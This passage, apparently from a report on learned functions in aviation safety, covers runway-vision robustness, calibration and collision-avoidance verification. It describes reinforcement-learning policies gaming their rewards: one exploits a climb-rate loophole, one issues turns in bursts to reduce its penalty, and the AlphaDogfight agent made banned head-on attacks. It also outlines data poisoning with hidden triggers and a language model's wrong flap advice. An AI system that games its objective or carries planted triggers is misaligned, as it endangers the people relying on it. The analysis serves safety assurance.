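In a robustness failure, a small change to an input that the network otherwise handles produces a wrong output. Paul and colleagues give the example of an image-recognition system that fails when noise, tilt or stretching subtly distorts the picture. The usual mathematical test is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an image x if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

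The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change in any single pixel. For the taxiing network, an engineer might require that the estimated offset change by no more than δ = 0.5 metres if none of the 128 input numbers changes by more than ε = 0.02.

A simplified calculation shows why barely visible changes can make a network fail this test. Over small changes, a network behaves almost like a single weighted sum. If each of the 128 weights has a size of 0.5, some positive and some negative, then shifting every input by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the offset adds 128 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 1.28 metres. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the offset typically changes by √128 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.11 metres. The worst case here is about 11 times the typical random case, and with a million inputs it would be 1,000 times. Tests with random noise can therefore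 make a network look far more robust than it is.

Local robustness has two weaknesses as a safety measure. It compares the network's output on an altered image with its output on the original, so a network that is six metres wrong on both passes. It also considers independent changes to pixels, whereas weather and flight usually darken, blur or rotate the whole picture.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, use a definition that avoids both problems. Their subject is visual landing, in which a network finds the runway's corners in the image and a conventional geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position. The corners' true coordinates are already known from a map. An error at an early stage can carry through to the position, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal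 mAP* (2025) also notes for a three-stage system. Theau and Ducoffe call the system robust on an image if

max ‖ŷ(θ) − y‖ ≤ ε_safe, taken over all θ in Θ

Here y is the true position, ŷ(θ) is the estimated position, θ is a camera rotation or a combination of rotation and contrast changes, and Θ is the range of changes allowed. The limit ε_safe is 1,000 metres, which is very generous for a landing.

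The median position error was about 200 metres on unaltered synthetic images, and about 70 metres even with the true corner positions supplied. The researchers then searched for the rotation and contrast that produced the largest error in each of 100 images. With up to 10 degrees of rotation and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, the median error passed 1,000 metres within two seconds of searching per image. For images taken within about 2,600 metres of the runway, rotations of around 15 degrees pushed the error past the limit in more than nine images in ten. Images taken further out needed about 30 degrees. A widely used gradient-based search method did no better than random guessing, so a developer who relied on it would have overrated the system.

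These results are less alarming than the large distances make them seem. Theau and Ducoffe recorded an error of 5,000 metres when the network found no runway or too few corners, so some of the "errors over 1,000 metres" are cases with no position at all, which other equipment could easily detect. They also rotated finished pictures and filled the empty edges with mirrored content, instead of rendering a new view from a banked aircraft. The pictures come from Bougacha and colleagues' data set, whose ODD already allows 10 degrees of bank in the last 2,500 metres. Rotating an image another 15 degrees can take it well outside that ODD, so some of these cases may be out-of-distribution errors more than robustness failures. In practice there is no sharp boundary between the two, because whether a change counts as small depends on what the training data contained.

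### The side marking at Grant County

A network can also give wrong answers on a clear picture taken in good light. During training, it can come to depend on any feature that helps reduce the loss, including one that usually accompanies the right answer but is not the reason for it. This dependence goes unnoticed until the feature appears where that answer is wrong.

The best example is *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022), which used the same simulated aircraft and runway as the lighting data but a larger network that took full colour images. It also closed the loop, so that each output of the network affected the next image it received. The network estimated offset and heading, a fixed formula converted these into a turn, the aircraft moved at 5 metres per second, and the simulator drew the next image. The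 researchers covered the possible positions and headings with a grid of about a million points and calculated which of them led the aircraft off the runway, meaning more than 10 metres from the centreline.

One group of failures began 110 metres along the runway, on its right-hand side. In the morning, the aircraft steered towards a painted strip at the side and left the runway. The formula steers the aircraft until the estimated offset is zero, so if the network estimates the offset from the wrong stripe, the aircraft follows that stripe.

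Chakraborty and Bansal then tested whether the marking was the cause. They covered it with a patch in the colour of the runway, and the aircraft completed its run. At night, when the marking was hardly visible, an aircraft starting from the same point also stayed on the runway. They then blended the marking as it looked in the morning into the night image at different strengths. The brighter the marking, the larger the error in the offset. Nothing else in the image had changed, so this is strong evidence that the marking caused the error. The reason the network depended on the marking is less certain, but presumably the centreline was the most prominent stripe in nearly all the training images, and nothing in training penalised the network for following any prominent stripe.

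Whether night was worse than morning depended on where the aircraft started. From other starting points, near the left edge and further along, it stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night because the centreline was too dark. The unsafe region was also larger on the right of the runway, where the camera, mounted on the right wing, had a narrower view of the runway. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), examined more lighting and weather conditions and again found that well-lit markings led to failures, while the aircraft's own shadow in the evening made little difference.

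Failures of this kind are rare enough to escape ordinary testing. When Chakraborty and Bansal ran simulations from random starting points, they needed an average of 145 simulations to find the side-marking failure once. The problem also occurs in settings other than runways. In their second case study, a network guiding an indoor robot planned a path into a wall, then planned a better one after they changed the wall's colour.

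### From wrong estimates to leaving the taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, approached the same task from the other direction. They did not look for particular images that cause trouble. Instead they measured how often a network is wrong and calculated what those errors would do to the aircraft. Their network was TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system for following taxiway centrelines. They sorted its heading estimates for 11,108 images into three categories:

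| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for the offset and fed both tables into a mathematical model of the controller and the aircraft. The two safety limits were 8 metres from the centreline and 35 degrees of heading.

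Two wrong estimates in a row can break the heading limit. For example, an aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The network estimates that it points left, which happens with 30.4% of such images, and the controller turns it right. The aircraft is now to the right of the centreline and pointing right. If the network then estimates that it is on the centreline and pointing left, the controller turns it right again, and the model counts the heading as over the limit. Multiplying the published percentages gives this sequence a chance of about 1%. The model has only three headings and five offsets, so this figure is not a prediction for a real aircraft.

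The multiplication also assumes that errors are independent. On a real taxiway the next frame looks much like the last, so a frozen network that is wrong once is likely to be wrong again. At Grant County, the side marking stayed in view and kept diverting the aircraft in the same direction. Two landing-gear switches that share a wet connector can likewise fail together. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume representative images and conditions that do not shift over time.

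Later work relaxed part of this assumption. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) splits Boeing's images into bright and dark sets and calculates a separate error rate for each. Pooling the two sets amounts to assuming that the light changes at random from one moment to the next, but a taxi run that starts in the dark usually stays dark. All of these closed-loop studies used only software models of the aircraft.

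### Confidence that does not match accuracy

The taxiing network returns an offset without indicating how reliable it is. Newer visual landing systems attach an uncertainty to each estimate, for example an ellipse around each runway corner that should contain the true corner 95% of the time. The uncertainty is calibrated if these regions contain the true corner as often as stated. If regions labelled 90% contain it in only 70% of cases, the system is overconfident.

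Calibration error puts a number on the mismatch. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, use several versions, of which the simplest is the average coverage error:

ACE = (1/|A|) · Σ |Ĉ(α) − α|

Here α is a stated level such as 0.90, Ĉ(α) is the share of true corners that fall inside the regions for that level, and A is the list of levels tested, for instance 0.01 to 0.99. A perfectly calibrated system scores zero. In the example above, the 90% level contributes an error of 0.20.

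Calibration matters because an aircraft's navigation software combines several position sources and gives less weight to those with greater stated uncertainty. Suppose the camera places the aircraft on the centreline with a stated typical error of 1 metre, and another sensor places it 10 metres to the right with a typical error of 3 metres. Weighting each position by one over the square of its stated error gives a combined offset of 1 metre. If the camera's typical error is really 10 metres and the system had reported that, the same two positions would have given an offset of about 9 metres, so understating the camera's error shifts the result by about 8 metres.

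Klushyn and colleagues, most of them at Airbus, used more than a million images from cameras on real aircraft approaching several airports by day, at dusk and dawn, and at night. They left an existing corner-finding network unchanged, trained an extra part to estimate its uncertainty, and adjusted the estimates using images they had held back. On approaches like those in the training data, the uncertainty was well calibrated for the corners but less so for the aircraft's position. The step from corners to position uses a linear approximation, as does the method in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026). Klushyn and colleagues found that this approximation becomes inaccurate far from the runway, where a small error in the image means a large error in position.

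They also ran the network on foggy approaches to Charlotte, which were unlike its training data. It failed in several frames, and its stated uncertainty did not consistently increase in those frames. The uncertainty estimate is learned from the errors the network makes on familiar images, so on unfamiliar ones both the visual estimate and its stated uncertainty can be wrong. The researchers warn that navigation software would then give failed visual estimates too much weight, and that a landing system needs another way to detect unfamiliar conditions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) pairs its uncertainty estimates with a check that rejects faulty outputs.

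A good calibration score has two further limits. Klushyn and colleagues calculated theirs only for runways that the network found, since a missed runway has no corner error to measure. The score also depends on the assumed shape of the error curve. On a standard set of photographs of people, replacing the usual bell curve with one that allows for more large errors cut the larger test network's average coverage error from 0.060 to 0.002. For landing, they kept the bell curve because the navigation software expects it. It fitted the familiar landing images well, but it allows for fewer of the rare large errors that matter most for safety.

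These are the only runway and taxiway results described so far that clearly come from cameras on real approaches. The researchers compared position estimates with accurate satellite reference positions, but the results do not cover control of the aircraft.

### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker can exploit these weaknesses by changing what the camera records, the data the network learns from, or the network itself.

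**Altered scenes.** Researchers have known since 2013 that someone with access to a network can calculate tiny changes to an image that make the network give a chosen wrong answer. The weighted-sum example shows why these changes have much more effect than random noise. Such an attack is harder in the physical world because the attacker controls an object in the scene rather than the pixels, and the object has to work at changing distances and angles, in different light, and for long enough to affect the aircraft. The Grant County marking shows that ordinary paint can be enough in a simulator, even though nobody designed it to cause an error.

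Recent work on printed patterns mostly concerns tasks other than landing. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) covers vehicle detection from the air, and *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) covers cameras that point almost straight down. A camera on a landing aircraft views the runway at an angle of about 3 degrees, so a pattern one metre long lying flat on the ground appears only as tall as an upright object of about 5 centimetres. Success against an overhead camera is therefore poor evidence that the same pattern would work against a landing system, though an upright object would not be foreshortened in this way.

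**Poisoned training data.** An attacker can add or alter training examples so that the network learns a wrong response. The errors may be general, or they may appear only when the image contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a trigger, because test images do not normally contain it.

Checking a sample of the data by hand offers limited protection. If someone had altered 100 of the combined taxiing network's 179,327 training images, a reviewer who inspected 1,000 images at random would have a 57% chance of missing all the altered ones. Whether 100 altered images would change the network's behaviour depends on the network and the alteration.

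Careful label checks can catch some poisoning as well as honest mistakes. Bougacha and colleagues started from a public database of runway corners and found that its positions were usually a few metres off, enough to make the labels unusable. They corrected the coordinates separately for each image source and removed runways that did not render properly. Similar checks could reveal a small malicious shift in the corners, but a trigger hidden in images whose labels look correct would be harder to find.

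**Tampered models.** Someone may also change a network's weights after training, or supply a ready-made network that already contains unwanted behaviour. Changing the weights resembles tampering with conventional software. The manufacturer can sign the approved file cryptographically, and the aircraft can reject any file that does not match. A signature does not help if the unwanted behaviour was there when the manufacturer signed the file. A reviewer might notice an extra condition in conventional code, but would not find the unwanted behaviour by reading a network's weights.

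None of the work described here involved an attack on an aircraft in flight. The evidence that altered scenes cause wrong outputs comes from images and simulations, and the argument about poisoning and tampering is based on how networks learn, not on known cases in aviation.

### Comparison with satellite-navigation spoofing

Attackers can deceive aircraft systems that use no machine learning. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals from several satellites. If a spoofer transmits imitation signals, the receiver can calculate a false position even though every component is working. Klushyn and colleagues list spoofing and jamming, which drowns out the signals, among the weaknesses of satellite-based landing systems. This is one of their arguments for visual landing, because a camera does not use those signals. A learned function that interprets camera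 images may therefore reduce exposure to satellite spoofing while adding exposure to deception through the camera.

A spoofed receiver calculates correctly from false data. An engineer can work out from its equations which false position a given set of signals will produce, and defenders know they have to ensure that the signals are genuine and consistent with one another. When paint on a runway misleads a network, the camera has recorded a real object correctly. The error arises in the network's calculation rather than in its input, so proving that the image is genuine does not prevent it.

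False lights or markings can mislead human pilots too, so altered scenes are not an entirely new danger. An attacker gains most from targeting a learned system when people would ignore the change. A pilot or runway inspector may see nothing wrong with a faded stripe or a patch of colour that shifts a network's estimate by several metres. An attacker who obtains a copy of a frozen network can test thousands of changes without going near an airport, and any weakness they find will exist in every aircraft that uses the same weights. An attacker can also act long before the flight by poisoning the training data.

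In other respects a spoofer has the advantage. A transmitter can affect every receiver within range, while a painted pattern works only where it is painted. The pattern may stop working in different light or after the developer retrains the network. An attacker who relied on a copy of the network must also reproduce the tested scene closely enough for the pattern to work on camera.

An aircraft that navigates by both satellite and camera is harder to deceive than one that uses either alone, because the attacker has to make the two agree. If false signals place the aircraft 30 metres to the left while the camera estimate is correct, the mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong. The navigation software can resolve the mismatch correctly only if the uncertainty stated for each source is realistic. Even without an attacker, on an approach like the foggy ones at Charlotte, a failed camera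 estimate with too small a stated uncertainty could outweigh a correct satellite position.

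## Learned controllers that act in ways nobody specified

The taxiing networks only estimated where the aircraft was, and a fixed formula turned each estimate into steering. Engineers can also train a network, called a policy, to output the action itself, such as a turn, a climb or an instruction to a pilot. They can check an estimated position against a measured one immediately, but whether a turn was right may depend on what happens over the next five minutes. They therefore often train policies by reinforcement learning, which uses a reward instead of correct answers.

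### Training a policy by reward

Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained a policy to direct two simulated airliners through a block of airspace. Every six seconds, the interval between radar updates in the UK, the policy receives a short list of numbers for each aircraft, including its distance from the route and the time since its last instruction. The policy outputs one of five actions: turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The simulator then moves both aircraft forward, and a formula written by the researchers gives a reward, R. Training adjusts the policy's weights to increase the expected total

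G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. A reward five minutes ahead counts for about 61% of its value, and one at the end of a 30-minute run for about 5%.

A second network, the critic, learns to predict this total from any situation. If the policy takes an action and the total turns out higher than the critic predicted, the training program makes that action more likely in similar situations, and less likely if the total is lower.

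### A reward with a missing constraint

Suppose an engineer wants a policy that clears aircraft to climb through the level of crossing traffic. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. With invented weights, the engineer might calculate this reward once a minute:

```
reward = 0
if below_cruise_level:
    reward -= 1
if horizontal_nm < 5 and vertical_ft < 1000:
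    reward -= 100
```

The climbing aircraft starts 4,000 feet below the other one and 32 miles away, and they close at 10 miles a minute. A careful controller would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two had passed. If this delays the climb by three minutes, the score drops by three points. A policy can avoid losing those points by clearing the aircraft to climb without stopping. In a simulator where every aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet per minute, the climbing aircraft is 1,000 feet above the other one after two and a half minutes, while they are still 7 miles apart.

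A heavy aircraft on a hot day might climb at only 1,500 feet per minute, and would then reach the other aircraft's level just as the gap fell to 5 miles. The policy has learned to use a loophole in the reward, which penalises losing separation but not relying on a climb rate that the aircraft may not achieve.

Raising the penalty from 100 to 10,000 would not help, because the straight climb never triggers it in this simulator. The engineer could add slow climbs to the training runs, but they would have to occur in more than 3% of runs to make clearing the aircraft straight up the worse choice. If a slow climb loses 100 points and happens with probability p, the straight climb still scores better whenever 100p is less than 3. A better reward would penalise any clearance that depends on a normal climb rate.

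Air traffic controllers make the same distinction when they talk about ensuring separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart without any further instructions. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues criticise an earlier learned controller whose reward penalised only actual losses of separation, because they think this allows many decisions that people would judge extremely unsafe in real operations.

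A related study shows that a count of separation losses can miss unsafe controlling. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, had instructors grade two software agents on exercises from the basic course for trainee controllers at NATS, the UK air traffic service. Hawk followed rules taken from experts, and Falcon searched for efficient flight paths that met stated safety requirements. Neither was a learned function. Neither agent lost separation, but both were graded unsatisfactory for safety. For Hawk, the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. A revised Hawk later passed in planning, coordination and general controlling, but still failed on safety.

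So an incomplete objective can mislead designers even when no machine learning is involved. But Hawk's developers could change a rule in response to a comment, whereas a learned policy needs retraining.

### What happened when researchers changed the reward

The first policy that Carvell, De Ath and colleagues trained had no penalty for issuing instructions. Its main reward depended on d, the aircraft's distance from the centre of its route in nautical miles:

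r = exp(−(d/6)²) − 1

This reward is zero on the centreline and about −0.03 one mile away from it. Small corrections therefore always increase the reward, and there is no penalty for issuing instructions. Over 100 test runs, the policy issued an average of 113 instructions per 30-minute run, often alternating between left and right. No human controller could work that way, because each instruction takes up radio time and a pilot's attention.

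The researchers then added a penalty that is largest immediately after an instruction and fades over the next minute. The average fell to 14.5, but the policy began to issue instructions in bursts, such as seven consecutive turns of 10 degrees, because closely spaced instructions incur a smaller total penalty than widely spaced ones. One instruction incurs 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.1, or 5.5 points before weighting. Six more at six-second intervals add only one point each, for a total of 11.5, while seven well-spaced instructions incur 38.5. The researchers added ordinary software that merges each burst into a single instruction, such as a 70-degree turn, and this halved the average to 7.2.

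Next they trained a policy to keep the two aircraft apart as well. The safety penalty depends on how close the aircraft are predicted to pass, so it applies long before the aircraft lose separation. This deals with part of the loophole described above, but only for aircraft flying at the same level. In 100 test runs the policy lost separation once. A comparison policy that could choose turns of up to 90 degrees lost it nine times.

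But the number of instructions rose again, to an average of 81 per run, even with the instruction penalty and the merging software still in place, probably because the safety penalty had a weight of 2.0 and the instruction penalty only 0.3. A change meant to improve safety had largely undone the earlier reduction in instructions. The researchers noticed because they counted instructions, and they might have missed a change in something they did not measure.

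### Why collision-avoidance tables became networks

Researchers have examined learned controllers for collision avoidance more closely than any others. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, advises turns. For each situation, its table holds a score for each of five options: no turn, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

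These tables are very large. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw calculation for ACAS X fills hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu still exceeds 2 gigabytes after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table, with one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

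Unlike the air traffic policy, the network is trained on a table that gives a target score for every situation it lists. An engineer can therefore detect errors by comparing the network's scores with the table's. But for situations between the table's entries, the network produces scores that nobody calculated in advance.

### Checking one decision at a time

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with a solver, a program that either finds an input that violates a property or proves that none exists. In one check, they proved that none of the 42 networks tested would advise "no turn" when an intruder was directly ahead and approaching.

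Other properties failed, including one requiring that "no turn" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is far away and much slower. The solver found violations of it in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice and so may continue a turn after the danger has passed. That may be reasonable, but they decided whether the behaviour was acceptable only after they had found it.

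Another violation was a real error. When the height difference is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", a network should either continue that turn or end it. The solver found an input for which the network did neither, which contradicted the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. In a few other cases the solver ran out of time.

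In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, considers small networks like these good candidates for early approval because they have only a few well-defined inputs, so engineers may be able to show that they contain no unintended behaviour. This would be much harder for a network that takes in a camera image. But each of these properties concerns a single output, and a series of outputs that all look reasonable can still result in a collision.

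### Following the whole encounter

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines whole encounters under very favourable assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

They worked backwards from collisions. They took all situations in which the aircraft are dangerously close, meaning within 500 feet horizontally at the same height, and divided them into about 1.27 million groups. For each group they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or they reached the start of an encounter, about 10 nautical miles out. To keep the number of positions manageable, they rounded the inputs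 to the networks. When they found a path to a collision, they replayed it with unrounded inputs to check that it was real.

The first real failures appeared within about a minute of computing. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but still could not get out of the way. A longer range might solve that problem. In a more worrying case, an intruder approached from behind. The aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

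In a third case, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder was directly behind, where its measured angle jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause of the collision.

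Random simulation rarely finds these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters with the aircraft at the same height, and found an average of 17 collisions per batch, or one in about 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different heights, they found about one in 21 million. These rates don't predict how often collisions would happen in real traffic, because the simulations made every combination of speeds and angles equally likely. In the same-height simulations, collisions occurred only when the protected aircraft was flying slower than about 450 feet per second, but the backward method found one at 880 feet per second. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* about tests that divide a system's inputs into boxes and try at least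 one example in each. Covering every box is necessary, but it can still miss a fault inside one.

Developers often judge collision-avoidance equipment by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without it. The turn back into the intruder's path shows that a system can do well on this measure, by preventing many more collisions than it causes, and still cause some.

Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the table they were compressed from, so their results don't show how many of the failures came from compression and how many were already in the table. The networks were also research prototypes. Still, the assumptions were so favourable that a safe system should have passed. They did prove that the system was safe when the protected aircraft was restricted to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounded inputs.

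Christensen and colleagues propose comparing the network with every entry in a simplified table and storing the entries where the two differ. In operation, the system checks the stored entries first and uses the network only if it finds no match. Their best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries. For turn advice, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table. It always agrees with the table at the listed points, but any error in the table remains, and the comparison does not cover situations between those points.

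### A network that did not turn away

Another avoidance network had no reference table. Boeing engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, and Osipychev of Boeing worked with Liu and Cofer of Collins to check it with a solver. Cofer reports that when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its aircraft away, as intended. But it failed to turn away when an approaching intruder had reached the minimum distance used in the analysis.

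Cofer classes this as unintended behaviour but does not give a cause. The cause may be that a policy's own actions determine which situations it trains on. As it gets better at avoiding other aircraft, it has fewer very close encounters, so it gets less practice where a wrong turn matters most. Engineers can counter this by starting some training runs with the aircraft already close together. Collins developed a demonstration in which a monitor could switch from the network to a conventional backup planner.

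Regulators have only recently begun to address functions trained in this way. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos wrote in 2024 that aviation had no adequate accepted method for showing that a reinforcement-learning system met the rules. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building safety arguments, but its worked example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. In June 2026, EASA extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03 of its *Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, with comments due by 12 August.

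### Head-on attacks in simulated air combat

In August 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. A reinforcement-learning agent from a small company, Heron Systems, won. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights, often by firing while the two aircraft flew straight at each other.

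US Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision, and the human pilot had followed this ban for years. The contest did not include the ban and rewarded damage to the opponent, so the agent was doing what its designers had trained it to do. Whether the tactic was a fault depends on how the agent would be used. A commander might accept the risk for an uncrewed aircraft in a war, but not in training with people on board. The simulation also gave the agent exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have.

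DARPA next moved learned agents to the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, some against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, and DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The tests show that developers can move such agents from a simulator to a real fighter under close supervision, but 21 flights are too few to measure the rate of rare failures.

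In 2025 Saab also let an AI agent from the company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter, with a pilot on board, against another Gripen. Two uncrewed US prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, made their first flights later that year, and Dassault has since reported its AI tests on the Rafale. A first flight mainly tests the aircraft and its basic controls, and automation on an uncrewed aircraft need not be learned, so these milestones are weak evidence about whether learned combat agents follow rules that their rewards leave out.

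### Learned agents that react to one another

The intruder in Bak and Tran's analysis flew straight. If both aircraft carry learned avoidance policies, each turn changes the situation for the other.

Suppose two aircraft meet head-on, one flying north and the other south, and each policy turns away from the side where its sensors place the other aircraft. If both turn right, they separate. If one turns right and the other left, they move to the same side and remain in conflict. When the aircraft are almost in line, a small sensor error can place the other aircraft on the wrong side. If this happens to each policy independently 30% of the time, exactly one will turn the wrong way in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of these encounters. They may recover a few seconds later, or both may reverse together. Tests against an intruder that flies straight would not reveal the problem, because a turn to either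 side would work.

Conventional equipment also has to coordinate, and two TCAS units do this by exchanging messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Designers can require learned policies to coordinate too, but without that requirement, policies trained together may develop a convention that nobody wrote down. One version might always turn right in a head-on encounter and the next version always left. Each would work with copies of itself, but a mixed pair would turn to the same side. By the test used earlier, this risk is new in degree. The argument for it rests on reasoning like this, not on a known accident.

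Carvell, De Ath and colleagues avoided the problem by having one policy direct both aircraft. Using one policy for all aircraft becomes harder as traffic grows, because each aircraft adds inputs and possible actions. With two aircraft, allowing turns of up to 90 degrees gave 37 actions.

### Policies that keep learning in service

All the policies described so far had fixed weights when researchers tested them. The FAA warns that a system that keeps learning in service may learn something inaccurate, or something that holds only in unusual conditions. It suggests that new regulations may be needed, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification.

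A system can lose an ability it rarely uses. Suppose a controller adjusts its response to ice on the wings after every flight, giving 1% weight to the latest flight and 99% to what it learned before. After 300 flights without ice, its last icy flight has about 5% of its original influence (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Training a neural network on new data can overwrite an old ability in a similar way, though not at such a steady rate. The controller may then perform worse the next time ice forms, even if its performance on ordinary days has improved.

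A learned controller can also learn unsafe behaviour from a run of good luck. For example, an avoidance policy that earns more reward for shorter detours might gradually pass closer to other aircraft. If the smaller margin causes a collision once in 10,000 encounters on average, there is an 82% chance that the first 2,000 will pass without one. Until a collision occurs, the smaller margin keeps earning more reward, so the policy may reduce it further.

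If each aircraft learns separately, their policies will also diverge. A fleet of 200 would soon have 200 different policies and 19,900 pairs of aircraft that could meet in the air, and no test before delivery could have covered them.

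## Language models, and the people who must catch AI errors

Many proposed uses of learned functions rely on a pilot or controller to notice a wrong output and correct it. The SafeTeam Consortium points out that current risk assessments treat a human as the primary safety barrier, while automation is moving that human from active control to passive oversight. How well the barrier works depends on whether people can recognise learned functions' errors, and some of the errors language models make are especially easy to believe.

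### What a pilot needs to catch an error

Suppose a pilot wants to level off at 6,000 feet but selects the wrong autopilot mode, so the aircraft keeps climbing at 1,000 feet per minute towards traffic at 7,000. The pilot has a minute to act, and can catch the error by knowing what each mode does and seeing on the display that a climb mode is active.

The runway-camera network's errors are harder to catch. It has no modes to learn, and its errors can have causes that nobody would think to put in a manual, such as the side marking at Grant County. The display shows no warning flag when the offset is wrong, because no part has failed, and any uncertainty it shows may be too small on unfamiliar images.

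Pilots also have little time near the ground. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second on a 3-degree path is 60 metres up about 16 seconds before touchdown. If the pilot takes five seconds to notice that the view outside doesn't match the display and another five to take control, about six seconds remain to correct the path or climb away. A pilot who is out of practice may need longer. In an ethics survey by EASA (2025), aviation professionals were concerned that human skills would fade as AI took over tasks.

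Pilots and controllers have years of experience spotting each other's mistakes. For example, a tired colleague might miss a radio call or set the wrong altitude. A neural network doesn't tire, and it makes mistakes that no colleague would, so this experience is a poor guide to when it will fail.

People can still work safely with an imperfect tool if they know its weak spots. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers already learn from daily use and from one another when they can depend on each tool and how to work around it when they can't. This is encouraging for machine-learning tools that give advice many times a day, but less so for an aid that a pilot consults only after an engine failure, which may happen once in a career. Retraining a tool could also move the weak spots that its users had learned to avoid.

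### How a language model produces a false answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing to assign a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. To answer a question, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

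P(answer | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × P(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂) × …

Further training makes correct and helpful answers more likely, but no step in this calculation checks the answer against the aircraft. The model can give the usual answer to similar questions when it is wrong for this one, in the same fluent style as a correct answer. This error is commonly called hallucination. Because each word depends on all the earlier ones, rephrasing a question can change the answer. The program may also choose at random among likely words, so the same question can get different answers.

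In *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), a fabricated answer contributed to simulated crashes. The researchers recruited 23 pilots to fly a fully loaded Beech G36 out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day. The handbook called for take-off with the flaps up in those conditions, whereas most training aircraft take off better with a little flap. Pilots in the control group could question a language model, Claude 3 Opus, by voice or text. A search program supplied the model with passages from aviation documents, including the aircraft's manual.

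Of the eleven pilots in this group who flew the second of two scenarios, two asked the model about the flap setting. Both got a wrong answer and crashed after take-off. Five of the nine who did not consult the model also crashed, so the wrong answer was not the only danger, and the model, Claude 3 Opus, is now several generations old. But it had access to the right manual and still gave the setting that suits most training aircraft. Most of the pilots already assumed that setting, so the answer removed a doubt that might have sent the two who asked back to the handbook.

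The other group had an alerting program, LISA, which compared the flight with past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked. Everyone in that group completed the second scenario. In the first, which involved a partial engine failure, 80% of them avoided a crash, while every pilot in the control group took off and crashed. The researchers had built LISA around accident reports and modelled the scenarios on real accidents, so the test suited LISA.

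### Errors that come with a reason

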